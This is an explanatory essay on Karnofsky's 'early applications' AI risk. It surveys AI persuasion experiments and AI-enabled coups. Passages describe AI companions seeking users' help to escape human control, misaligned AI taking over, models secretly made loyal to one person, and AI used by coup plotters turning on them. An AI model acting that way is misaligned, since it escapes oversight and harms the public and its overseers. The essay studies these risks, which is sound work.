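# Early applications of transformative AI as a risk in Holden Karnofsky's writing

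## What Karnofsky wrote and where early applications sit in his list

"Early applications of AI" is one of six issues that the American philanthropist and writer Holden Karnofsky listed in 2023 as ways advanced AI could change the long-run future. An early application is a use of AI, good or bad, that has large effects before AI becomes a general accelerator of science and technology. The idea is that powerful AI may become useful for some purposes before others, and if one of those early uses has large enough effects, people may live with the results long after AI has spread to everything else.

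Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety planning (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*). His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founded it in January 2021, before he wrote either of the texts below. Her roughly 241 million shares, including some of his options and stock units, were worth about $14.2 billion at the price of the company's spring 2026 funding round (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). The co-founders have promised to give away most of their fortunes. The stake is more relevant to Karnofsky's opinions about AI companies than to his remarks about early applications.

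Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and "misaligned AI" to mean AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Much of his writing before the 2023 list was about how misaligned AI might come about and how it could defeat humanity.

### The test and the six issues

The list comes from *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes. In the blog's guide to its AI posts, he puts this post under "Other high-stakes risks of AI", separate from the pieces on misalignment.

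Karnofsky includes an issue in his list only if AI changes the picture in some way besides bringing the future forward, and only if the future could turn out durably and dramatically different depending on what people do. He bases this filter on a view he rejects, which is that AI mostly speeds things up. On that view, people do the same good and bad things faster, the world reaches the same future early, and nobody needs to prepare for anything in particular. A dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow would qualify for the list. A cancer drug that arrives in 2035 instead of 2060 would help a great many people, but it wouldn't qualify because it was coming anyway.

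Misaligned AI comes first. Developers train AI systems by trial and error, the training may produce aims nobody intended, and a powerful enough system with such aims could take control of the world, in which case the other five issues stop mattering. Next come power imbalances: one country, coalition or company becoming far stronger than others because it leads in AI. If AI can pack hundreds of years of technical progress into a few months, a lead of a few months is worth hundreds of years. (Karnofsky adds the opposite worry, that dangerous abilities could spread too widely before anyone has assessed them.)

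Early applications are the third issue on Karnofsky's list. The fourth is new life forms, meaning AI systems or simulated "digital people". Anyone who can copy such beings freely can also copy voters, and much of ethics and law would need rethinking. The fifth is persistent policies and norms. A society's strong protections for animals, or its indifference to them, might persist through a period of explosive technical change. The last issue is the speed of development itself. People may adapt badly to very rapid change, so agreements or regulations that limit the pace could help.

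Power imbalances concern who leads in AI, while early applications concern what people use it for first, and the two can vary separately. A country with a long lead might use AI for tutoring software or for propaganda. Persuasion tools might ruin public debate even if half a dozen rivals were equally advanced and none gained power over the others. The two categories also overlap, since an army of machines is a use of AI that can determine who holds power. Karnofsky does not discuss this overlap in the post, and his passage on early applications contains no military example.

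### Four links, mostly unargued

Each of the five sentences in that passage contains a "maybe", a "perhaps" or a "could". Karnofsky's example is that, by default, AI systems will perhaps soon be powerful persuasion tools and cause "wide-scale societal dysfunction" before they speed up science. With effort, people might make it more likely that early systems serve education and truth-seeking instead of manipulation or "entrenching what we already believe". More generally, he suggests that AI could have many predictably beneficial or disruptive uses before it speeds up everything, and that mapping these uses today and pushing for particular ones might have a lasting effect.

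Spelled out, the reasoning has four links:

1. AI becomes good at some tasks before others.
2. At least one of these early abilities has large effects on society before AI accelerates science and technology across the board.
3. Those effects last, even through the upheaval that follows.
4. People who act in advance can change which use comes first.

Karnofsky suggests the four in the Cold Takes post but doesn't argue for them. He does argue, in a summary of an earlier series of posts, for the acceleration that gives "early" its meaning. For most of economic history, he says, more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources. That loop stopped a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources made people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could do research would restart the loop, with AIs in place of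 the extra people. If he is right, the periods before and after the acceleration are fairly distinct, and it makes sense to ask what happens in the first.

The first link needs little defense, and the philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse give a more careful version of it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to speed up fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, more than fields that wait on slow or costly experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. Their argument is about branches of research, so it doesn't settle whether AI will master persuasion before biology. Whether the second link holds is a factual question, and the answer will vary from one use to the next.

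The third link is the problem, because Karnofsky's own test requires lasting effects. Persuasive AI could do a great deal of harm early on and still not belong on his list if society recovered or if the centuries' worth of change that followed erased the damage. He does not explain in the passage how the harm would last, but he comes closer elsewhere in the post. He suggests, under persistent norms, that people's ethical views may change more slowly than their technology, and he imagines, under new life forms, someone creating billions of self-replicating AI systems to promote an ideology. Either idea could explain how a belief that AI entrenched early might survive, but he does not make the connection.

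### Why the first uses might leave a mark

MacAskill and Moorhouse supply most of what is missing. They argue against a view related to the one Karnofsky rejects. On this view, all work except alignment can wait, because superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans) will solve every other problem if it is aligned, and nothing else will matter if it isn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. For example, they see limited point in paying more people to search for drug candidates by hand if AI will soon do it far better. But they think waiting is a mistake in two kinds of case.

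In one kind of case, the problem arrives before the AI that could manage it. AI able to disrupt a society's collective reasoning might well come before AI able to govern that disruption competently. Or a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country. The group would then also control the better AI that came later, so the rest of the population would have nobody to ask for help. This seems the best argument for the third link, because it requires only that an early event decides who gives orders to the later systems. It would hold even if people didn't stay persuaded or laws didn't stay in force.

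In the other kind of case, an opportunity disappears. MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons why it might:

- Precedents stick. Countries are now forming norms and laws on autonomous weapons, which could affect whether they build drone armies later. The last significant international agreement on outer space has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged.
- Some things take years however clever the available advice is. Treaties need negotiating, and politicians and chief executives serve for years, so the people in charge when AI takes off may be people whom others chose long before.
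- Rivals will agree to share only while none of them knows who will win. A country with a 20 per cent chance of taking everything may prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent: the expected share is the same and the gamble is gone. Once the race is over, the winner has no reason to offer such a deal.

These points apply unevenly to early applications. The point about rivals concerns bargains over power and has little bearing on whether schools or advertisers get capable AI first. The point about precedent applies better. The internet still reflects early choices about technical protocols and about who is liable for what users post, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the first rules for AI agents to matter in a similar way. Yet all of these are cases in which something persisted, so they show that early choices can last but not how often they do. Plenty of early uses of past technologies presumably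 left no trace. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing now for technologies they expect to arrive late, such as nanotechnology or tools that reshape people's preferences.

Their remarks on speed imply another way early harm could have lasting effects, even if the harm itself doesn't last. They imagine the last century's changes squeezed into a decade, in which case the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. If decisions of that weight come in quick succession, the state of a society's judgement at the outset matters a good deal. A public recently confused by persuasion tools might recover within a few years, but the decisions it made in the meantime could be hard to reverse.

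On the fourth link, MacAskill and Moorhouse hold that the order of AI applications is not fully inevitable, since much depends on which projects AI companies consider worth a major investment. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) build on this in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They want people to speed up the development of tools for forecasting and collective decisions, tools for negotiating and verifying treaties, and tools aimed at particular dangers, such as automated alignment research. This takes fairly ordinary work, such as gathering datasets or building a forecasting system now, so that these uses are among the first to benefit once AI does large amounts of research.

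It is uncertain how much this could change the order. Commercial demand will decide a lot, and a push from outside might gain only months, though MacAskill and Moorhouse think a few months could be enormously useful during very fast progress. AI development may also tend toward the wrong order by default. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automating AI research could affect whether offensive capabilities arrive before the defences against them, and that safety work may be harder to speed up than capabilities work because safety is harder to measure.

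Karnofsky originally asked which transformative use of AI will come first. All of this is about changing the order rather than forecasting it.

### The question from 2022

In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky (2022) listed questions to which he thought good answers could direct large amounts of money and talent. One is "What are the most likely early super-significant applications of AI?"

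He contrasted it with a view he thought was common among effective altruists, the movement devoted to doing as much good as possible with limited resources. In that view, AI goes quickly from modest uses, such as laboratory demonstrations, digital assistants and search, to doing any intellectual task far better than any human, and it transforms the world or takes it over. Karnofsky considered this possible, but he also thought that AI in a single narrow domain could change the world, and the strategic situation, well before AI became highly general.

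Karnofsky names his three examples briefly in the main text and explains them in the appendix. Armies and police forces might come to rely on AI-controlled robots, which would change how coups work, as people competed for control of the machines. Narrow "persuasion AIs" might manipulate people extraordinarily well and at scale. Narrow AIs might also solve particular scientific problems, such as modelling how proteins interact, before AI could advance science as a whole. The protein example fits even though it is not a threat on its face, because Karnofsky was asking about significance, and a very beneficial use can be significant.

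He kept only one of the three, persuasion, in the 2023 passage, and he has since come to rate it lower. In a July 2025 interview that the careers charity 80,000 Hours published as *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he called AI's ability to persuade strangers an overrated risk and named the automation of AI research as the main thing to watch.

Karnofsky said he would study the question by brainstorming and then talking to people who knew both the most advanced AI systems and the industries that might use them. He also suggested posing the possibilities as questions on prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus. He thought the subject was harder to work on alone than most of the others on his list. If researchers could identify a few likely areas, people worried about the long-run future could take jobs in those industries and understand them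 before AI made them enormously important. At the time he knew of nobody working on the question. There were essays about future technologies, but he didn't usually find thorough reasoning in them about how likely each development was.

In 2022 Karnofsky asked which uses of transformative AI would come first and how people could prepare. In 2023 he asked which uses should come first and how people could bring that about. The second question is harder because answering it takes a value judgement and some means of influence as well as a forecast.

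### His priorities, and how far the doubt reaches

In the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky wishes that more thought were going into early applications, but doubts whether anyone can yet say anything "that we expect to hold up" about which ones we should hope come first. He is most confident of two broad ideas: that it is bad if AI systems defeat humanity in pursuit of their own goals, and good if good decision-makers make the key decisions. Even the second is hard to apply, because it is difficult to tell in advance who the good decision-makers are. He therefore puts misaligned AI at the top of his list. He thinks it is likely by default, sees real hope of preventing it, and believes it gets too little attention compared with the more natural wish to see one's own side win. He describes this ranking as "far from absolute".

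The doubt seems to count more against promoting good uses than against preventing bad ones. Someone who wants a certain use to come first has to believe that it is good, that it will still look good in a world nobody can picture yet, and that it is better than whatever it displaces. Wanting to stop AI from helping a general overthrow an elected government requires believing much less, and people who disagree about nearly everything else can agree on it. Karnofsky's ranking fits this pattern, because the goal he trusted enough to put first was avoiding a disaster.

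Many harms come from the same skills that make AI useful, so nobody can block them as separate products. The skill that lets a system explain algebra patiently to a particular child also helps it persuade a particular voter, and people will disagree about where teaching ends and manipulation begins. A rule against manipulative AI therefore deserves less confidence than a rule against AI-assisted coups.

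The other complication is that it is easier to judge which applications to delay than which to speed up, but delaying them is harder. Forethought points out that one group can often speed up a beneficial use without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may need consensus. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* explains that Forethought therefore limits its proposal to speeding up uses that increase safety.

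Karnofsky's doubt also applies only partly to some good uses. People can use a tool that makes forecasts more accurate without committing to a view of what the future should contain, and MacAskill and Moorhouse favour better decision-making because it helps with problems nobody has thought of yet. Better forecasting would also help a would-be dictator plan, so it is not safe in everyone's hands. Still, Karnofsky's doubt is a much stronger objection to ranking, say, medicine ahead of materials science than to improving forecasts, and it barely weakens the case for keeping AI out of coups.

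## Persuasion, and the hope for education and truth-seeking

In his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky explained why he had come to doubt the danger of persuasion, his only example of an early danger in 2023. He said people use the word for too many things, including cybercrime and the sabotage of research. He is unconvinced by the scenario in which a bad actor, or an AI acting for itself, talks strangers into things or "mind-hacks" them by finding exactly the right words.

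Karnofsky argued that a million more scientists would advance a science a great deal, but a million more persuasion experts would barely move voters. He said political campaigns have spent heavily on clever people for decades and have learned simple lessons, such as talking about the issues on which voters already agree with you. He knew of studies in which AI shifted people's stated opinions a lot, but he thought most of them asked about subjects that people had never considered and would never act on, whereas changing a vote or a habit is very hard.

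He made an exception for AI companions. He argued that people care more about their relationships than their beliefs, and will do absurd or violent things that their friends believe in. If 1 or 10 per cent of the population were loyal to an AI companion that sought their help escaping human control, the humans trying to stay in charge would be much worse off. He also expects an everyday harm, which he compared to junk food. A companion that listens and flatters perfectly could satisfy a user's immediate wish for company but leave them without a family. He thinks it is probably wise not to try an AI companion at all.

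Karnofsky seems to have changed his mind about mass persuasion late. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 piece of his for the scenario of a hostile foreign actor using personalised political content to cause civil unrest. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because Karnofsky didn't specify a route in the 2023 passage, and manipulation by companions would fit it just as well.

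### What the experiments measured

In most of the trials, people rate their agreement with a political statement, talk by text with a chatbot that argues for one side, and then rate their agreement again. A control group chats about something else.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, with 76,977 responses from UK adults, 19 models and 707 issues. An average persuasive chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale in about nine minutes. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked better than storytelling or moral appeals. The team trained a second model to predict which of a dozen draft replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a small open model that can run on a laptop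 roughly matched GPT-4o, which was then one of OpenAI's main models. The most persuasive combination the team could estimate moved opponents by 26.5 points, and about 30 per cent of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

Karnofsky discounts results like these, since few people have firm views on 707 policy issues. Elections are a harder test. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in which Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before national votes in three countries. Two months before the 2024 US election, with about 2,300 participants, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In 2025, among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters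 by about 10 points.

The American figures partly support Karnofsky, because people who had heard about both candidates for years changed their views less than people do on an obscure policy. But the Canadian and Polish figures are as large as those for ordinary policy questions, and he can't explain them by saying that nobody had thought about the election. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

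There is also evidence against his claim about behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation of about seven minutes raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. However, the chatbots that changed the most minds were not the ones that collected the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. This is close to the campaigners' lesson Karnofsky quoted, about working with the agreement you have. Signing a petition is also much easier than changing one's vote.

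The most direct test of his point about clever minds is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 14. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies beat the AI average. When real money was involved, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence in the pound, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years.

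Skill evidently counts for more than Karnofsky allowed, but the reason for the AI's lead fits his argument. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached. The AI won by making more checkable claims, true or false, rather than by finding a brilliant message that no human had thought of. If that is the whole explanation, smarter systems may be only slightly more persuasive, because people can read only a limited amount.

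Information may not fully explain why models persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that telling OpenAI's GPT-5 to rely on information cut its persuasive effect from about 20 points to 11. The model was more persuasive when left to choose its own approach, and it then used calls to action unusually often.

In the 2025 interview Karnofsky said that studies of political persuasion could give an early warning of something worse, and he singled out the work of Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, with 10,417 participants, chatbots did no better than campaign videos. (Open Philanthropy funded the research, and Karnofsky commented on the paper.) Less than a year later Kalla and two of his co-authors from that study tested newer models on 19,145 people, and every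 model was more persuasive than the campaign adverts. On immigration the chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human advocate's video. The minimum-wage comparison is weaker, because the human video failed to display and the researchers used a figure from the earlier study instead. These results are a long way from mind-hacking, but they are some of the warning that Karnofsky said to watch for.

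### How fast the effects fade

Most people drift back towards their old opinions after the conversation ends.

| What people discussed | Right after the chat | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK policy issues, with GPT-4o | (full effect) | 36–42% of the effect left after a month | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| US presidential candidates | 2–3 points | about a third left after a month | Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* |
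| College fees for undocumented immigrants in the US | about 13 points | about 5 points after five weeks | Chen and colleagues |
| UK policy issues, with newer models | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after a median of ten months | Hackenburg and colleagues |

People persuaded by human experts drifted back at least as far, and after ten months the researchers could detect no effect from the human experts. AI's effects therefore last well by the standards of persuasion research. But they are still small after nearly a year, so a single conversation seems unlikely to pass Karnofsky's test of durability unless it changes a decision that people make while the effect lasts, such as how to vote in an election.

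### From a trial to an election

Suppose that, a month before 10 million people vote, one campaign advertises on Facebook and offers every voter a dollar to talk with its chatbot. Chen and colleagues ran such an advert: 8,253 people saw it, and 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages. Rand estimated in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that one in 25 American participants switched their voting intention. Together, these figures give a rough estimate of how many voters the campaign's chatbot would win over.

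1. A response rate of 0.9 per cent gives about 88,000 conversations.
2. One in 25 switches, which makes about 3,500 people.
3. A third of the effect is left on election day, or about 1,200 people.
4. If all of them come from the rival candidate, the margin moves by about 2,400 votes, or 0.02 per cent of the total.

If the rate were one in ten, as in Canada and Poland, and half the effect lasted, the margin would move by about 0.09 per cent. That would change the result of only an extraordinarily close election. Both figures are probably too high, since people who take paid surveys seem to engage with a chatbot more than people who click on an advert.

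The whole effort would be affordable, at about $325,000 at the prices Chen and colleagues paid. They put the cost of persuading a voter at $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by conventional advertising, but this comparison favours chatbots because it assumes that adverts keep 1 per cent of their experimental effect in real life and that chatbots keep all of it. The median expert they surveyed said 14 per cent for adverts, which would cut the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter. The obstacle is that hardly anyone wants to talk to the chatbot. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same point about digital content in general.

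A chatbot could sway more votes if people already talk to it for other reasons. If 3 million of the 10 million voters discussed politics with one company's assistant in the last month of the campaign, and the company had quietly tilted it towards a candidate, the margin would move by 80,000 votes, or 0.8 per cent, at the American rates. That is enough to decide some elections. Ordinary chats would presumably persuade less than those in a purpose-built trial, and someone might notice the tilt. Even so, whoever controls an assistant that a large part of the public already uses seems to pose a greater danger than campaigns that buy persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could gain this influence even if every campaign had equal access to the best models.

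### What stronger systems might do

These results come from particular models and don't establish how persuasive AI could become. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that using ten times more computing power in training adds only about 1.6 points of persuasion. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after their initial training, so persuasiveness could jump suddenly without a bigger model. There may also be hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded, as some theories of communication predict, but nobody knows where they are.

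Karnofsky accepts this. In the same interview he said that if AI took over AI research and improved very quickly, even mind-hacking would again be a possibility, and people would have little time to react. His 2025 view is therefore a judgement about which danger to watch first.

The trials also don't cover the case that worries him most. They test one conversation, or a few, between strangers, whereas a companion could have thousands with someone who trusts it, and could reinforce any opinion before it faded. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users form attachments to them. That is a reasonable guess, but a fourteen-minute chat about policy is very little evidence either way.

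### Debunking and teaching

*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence for Karnofsky's hope that early AI might serve truth-seeking. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and a chatbot then answered that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered two months later. Waldron reports a follow-up in which the arguments also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect did not depend on the machine's supposed authority.

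People turn out to listen to evidence even on subjects they care about, which is good news. It is less clearly good news about AI, because a propagandist can also supply the stream of relevant claims that persuades them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with experts, listeners were about as likely to feel that their partner had made things up whether few or many of the partner's claims were false. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. If the audience can't tell true claims from false ones, the outcome depends on the people who build and instruct the system.

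Warnings make people somewhat harder to persuade, but they can also make people resist accurate information. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compares a plain "AI-generated" label with one that also quotes the chatbot's instructions to persuade, and reports that disclosing the intent weakens the persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the chat also has a protective effect. Neither kind of warning makes people immune, given how far Lin's forewarned voters moved. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot instructed not to deceive tried to correct misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. A party that convinced its supporters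 that chatbots are biased could therefore make them less receptive to accurate corrections as well as to propaganda.

The other half of Karnofsky's fear, "entrenching what we already believe", has had less study. Lin's chatbots slightly strengthened people's support for a candidate they already preferred, and in the petition trials AI got people to act on positions they agreed with. People who choose an assistant that shares their politics might have their views strengthened a little, and be prompted a little to act on them, every day.

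People do use chatbots to learn. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) classified a large sample of messages from consumer accounts and found that about a tenth asked for tutoring or teaching. About 2 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection, but this is a poor measure of AI companion use because people who want a companion often use a dedicated app.

Whether AI tutoring helps students learn seems to depend on how schools use it. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led sessions with the company's AI tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress there, and that stronger pupils gained most. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) found that access to a tutor at a US university lowered final grades by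 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course. Having teachers lead the sessions may explain much of the difference, but the two trials differ in so many other ways that it is hard to be sure. Karnofsky's hope that education would be an early use of AI has largely come true, but that doesn't mean this use does much good.

### Real influence campaigns

Outside the laboratory, there is so far more evidence that AI has increased the output of documented campaigns than that it has increased their influence. OpenAI (2024), in *AI and Covert Influence Operations*, described five covert campaigns that had used its models to write posts and comments. It rated none of them above 2 on a six-point scale of reach, meaning that they posted on several platforms without reaching a real audience. Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, studied a website with ties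 to Russia before and after it began to use AI. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones, though a survey of that kind can't show whether the site changed anyone's vote.

Those campaigns mostly produced things for people to read. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. In the 2025 trials, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model, so the poor record of AI-written posts may not predict how the newer campaigns will do.

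## AI-controlled armies and police

People can still refuse an AI's requests no matter how persuasive it becomes, but a robot soldier that follows every order replaces a human who could have refused. Karnofsky mentions people competing for control of such robots in one sentence of *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century* (2022), but does not explain there how the robots would change a coup.

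### Why a coup needs so many people

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs other people to pass on orders, drive vehicles, arrest ministers and hold back crowds. Any of these people can refuse, stall or warn the other side. The leaders of the August 1991 coup in Moscow included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they had tanks in the streets. But the coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite units would not storm the parliament building.

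Soldiers who refuse orders often fail to stop an operation. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so his superiors replaced him and the army went in anyway. Relying on human soldiers protects against plots mostly because a plotter needs a great many people and can't be sure of all of them. Suppose that everyone who joins a plot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot that needs 1,000 people then has about a 37 per cent chance of staying secret, and a plot that needs ten has a 99 per cent chance. This is only an illustration, because real plotters choose their accomplices carefully and soldiers watch what other soldiers do.

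Robots could remove the protection in four steps:

1. Armies and police forces give machines the jobs that people do now, for ordinary reasons such as saving soldiers' lives or keeping up with a rival.
2. At some point the machines can carry out a whole operation without the people who remain, so those people can no longer stop it by refusing.
3. Control of the force then depends on who can give the machines orders or change their software.
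4. Whoever has that control can turn the force on the government or the public with only a handful of accomplices.

The second step matters most, and it is a question of degree. If 10,000 drones need 2,000 technicians to arm and repair them, the technicians can still stop work. But a coup may be over in a day, so a strike that grounds the drones the following week would come too late. An army could therefore lose much of this protection while still employing many people.

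MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the argument to what happens after a coup. A dictator depends on a coalition of supporters who administer the state and prevent uprisings, and can abandon a leader they dislike. If AI that obeys the dictator did that work, the supporters would lose their leverage over the dictator. On this view, automating the tax office and the ministries matters as well as automating the army.

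A thousand soldiers also each decide separately whether to obey, while a thousand robots running copies of one model will tend to make the same decision because they share the same training. This reduces the thousand chances of exposure in the example above to roughly one. The shared training could also help the defenders, since a model that reliably refused to take part in a coup would refuse in every robot.

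### Who might take control

In the July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky described two ways this could happen. In one, a head of state hands the military over to robots and drones much faster than anyone else and gains a huge advantage. The leader's country need not be the most powerful at the start, because recklessness could make up for some of the difference. In the other, AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces until it is more or less in charge of the military, but someone at an AI company, or someone who hacked into one, has secretly made it loyal to them. Karnofsky thinks putting AI in charge of a military would be a bad idea but might happen.

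Karnofsky pointed out that no society has had to deal with a large part of its population being completely loyal to one person, with no conscience and no second thoughts. Disloyalty in an ordinary army is patchy, so when one officer takes a bribe, another can report it. A secret loyalty in a widely used model would be present in every copy, and everyone would go on trusting the system until it acted on that loyalty.

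MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the threat from foreign enemies. They note that a cyberattack on an automated army would be especially attractive because it could give the attacker control of the weapons as well as disable them. They also think a company at the technological frontier might build its own army. They estimate that a single large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. This leaves out the difficulty of making and steering billions of drones, but it suggests that a private army could be easy to hide.

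The fullest treatment is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which Forethought published. They argue that advanced AI makes coups easier in three ways, even in established democracies:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI that is openly loyal to them personally.
- People who build AI could give it a secret loyalty.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than any human at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

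Karnofsky's two stories correspond to the first two. Sole access differs because it could help a group take power while the army still consisted of people. A small group with the equivalent of thousands of brilliant strategists might divide the generals or win them over.

### Less likely than AI takeover, and perhaps worse

Karnofsky compared these power grabs with a takeover by misaligned AI, and presented his views as intuitions. He guessed that a human takeover was less likely, though he didn't know by how much and thought the gap might be small. He thought a human takeover would probably be at least as bad, because people who want to rule the world are disproportionately bad and a human ruler seemed more likely than an AI to be vindictive or to want others to suffer. He concluded that people who worry about AI had concentrated a little too much on misalignment and that power grabs deserved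 more attention.

A human coup could lead to an AI takeover, though the comparison treats the two dangers as alternatives. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, a commenter argued that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power and can't easily have humans monitor them at the same time. If the systems had aims of their own, the plotter would have given them an excellent opportunity to take power themselves. This seems right, and it makes human power grabs somewhat more important than Karnofsky's ranking implies, because some of the probability he assigns to AI takeover may come from scenarios that begin with a human coup.

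A robot army fits two headings on Karnofsky's 2023 list, because it is an early use of AI and the harm is an imbalance of power. In 2022 he imagined people competing for control of their own country's forces, but in 2025 he mostly discussed taking over the world. He said it was hard to imagine AI helping anyone do that while it was still worse at research than a good human team. A coup in one country requires much less capability, because the plotters only have to overpower people who live there. Machines with no research ability might be enough. A national coup is therefore a better example of an early application than a world takeover.

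It is also clearer how AI-controlled armies and police could have lasting effects than how mass persuasion could. Dictatorships usually weaken when the dictator dies or loses supporters. Karnofsky suggested that a ruler might create digital copies of themselves to supervise everyone indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a simpler method, in which the regime saves a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce from that copy. Either method would need more advanced AI than the coup itself, but a group that already ran the country would be well placed to get it.

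### Support for decisions and replacement of people

Much of what armed forces want from AI today is help with decisions, such as sorting intelligence, planning operations or suggesting targets. An officer who reads an AI's summary can still refuse an order, so this use leaves most of the human check on leaders in place. It does weaken that check somewhat, because if a model does the planning that used to take fifty staff officers, fifty fewer people might leak the plan.

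Surveillance works in a similar way. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees for a population of 16 million, and each of them knew something about what the state was doing. A government that used AI to read everyone's messages would need far fewer employees.

Weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves replace the person who decides to fire. The US defense department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons required designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it did not require a person to approve each attack. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target, because jamming can cut the radio link to the operator. A person still launches these drones and usually picks the target. Such systems remove people from the final moments of an attack, but they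 are far from an army that could take a capital by itself.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over who sets the limits on military AI reached the courts in 2026. Anthropic, Karnofsky's employer, was willing to let the US military use its Claude models in war, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or killing without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, and a $200 million contract collapsed over the disagreement.

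Months of negotiations failed, and President Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic denied this, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. In March, Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Trump also banned the company across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

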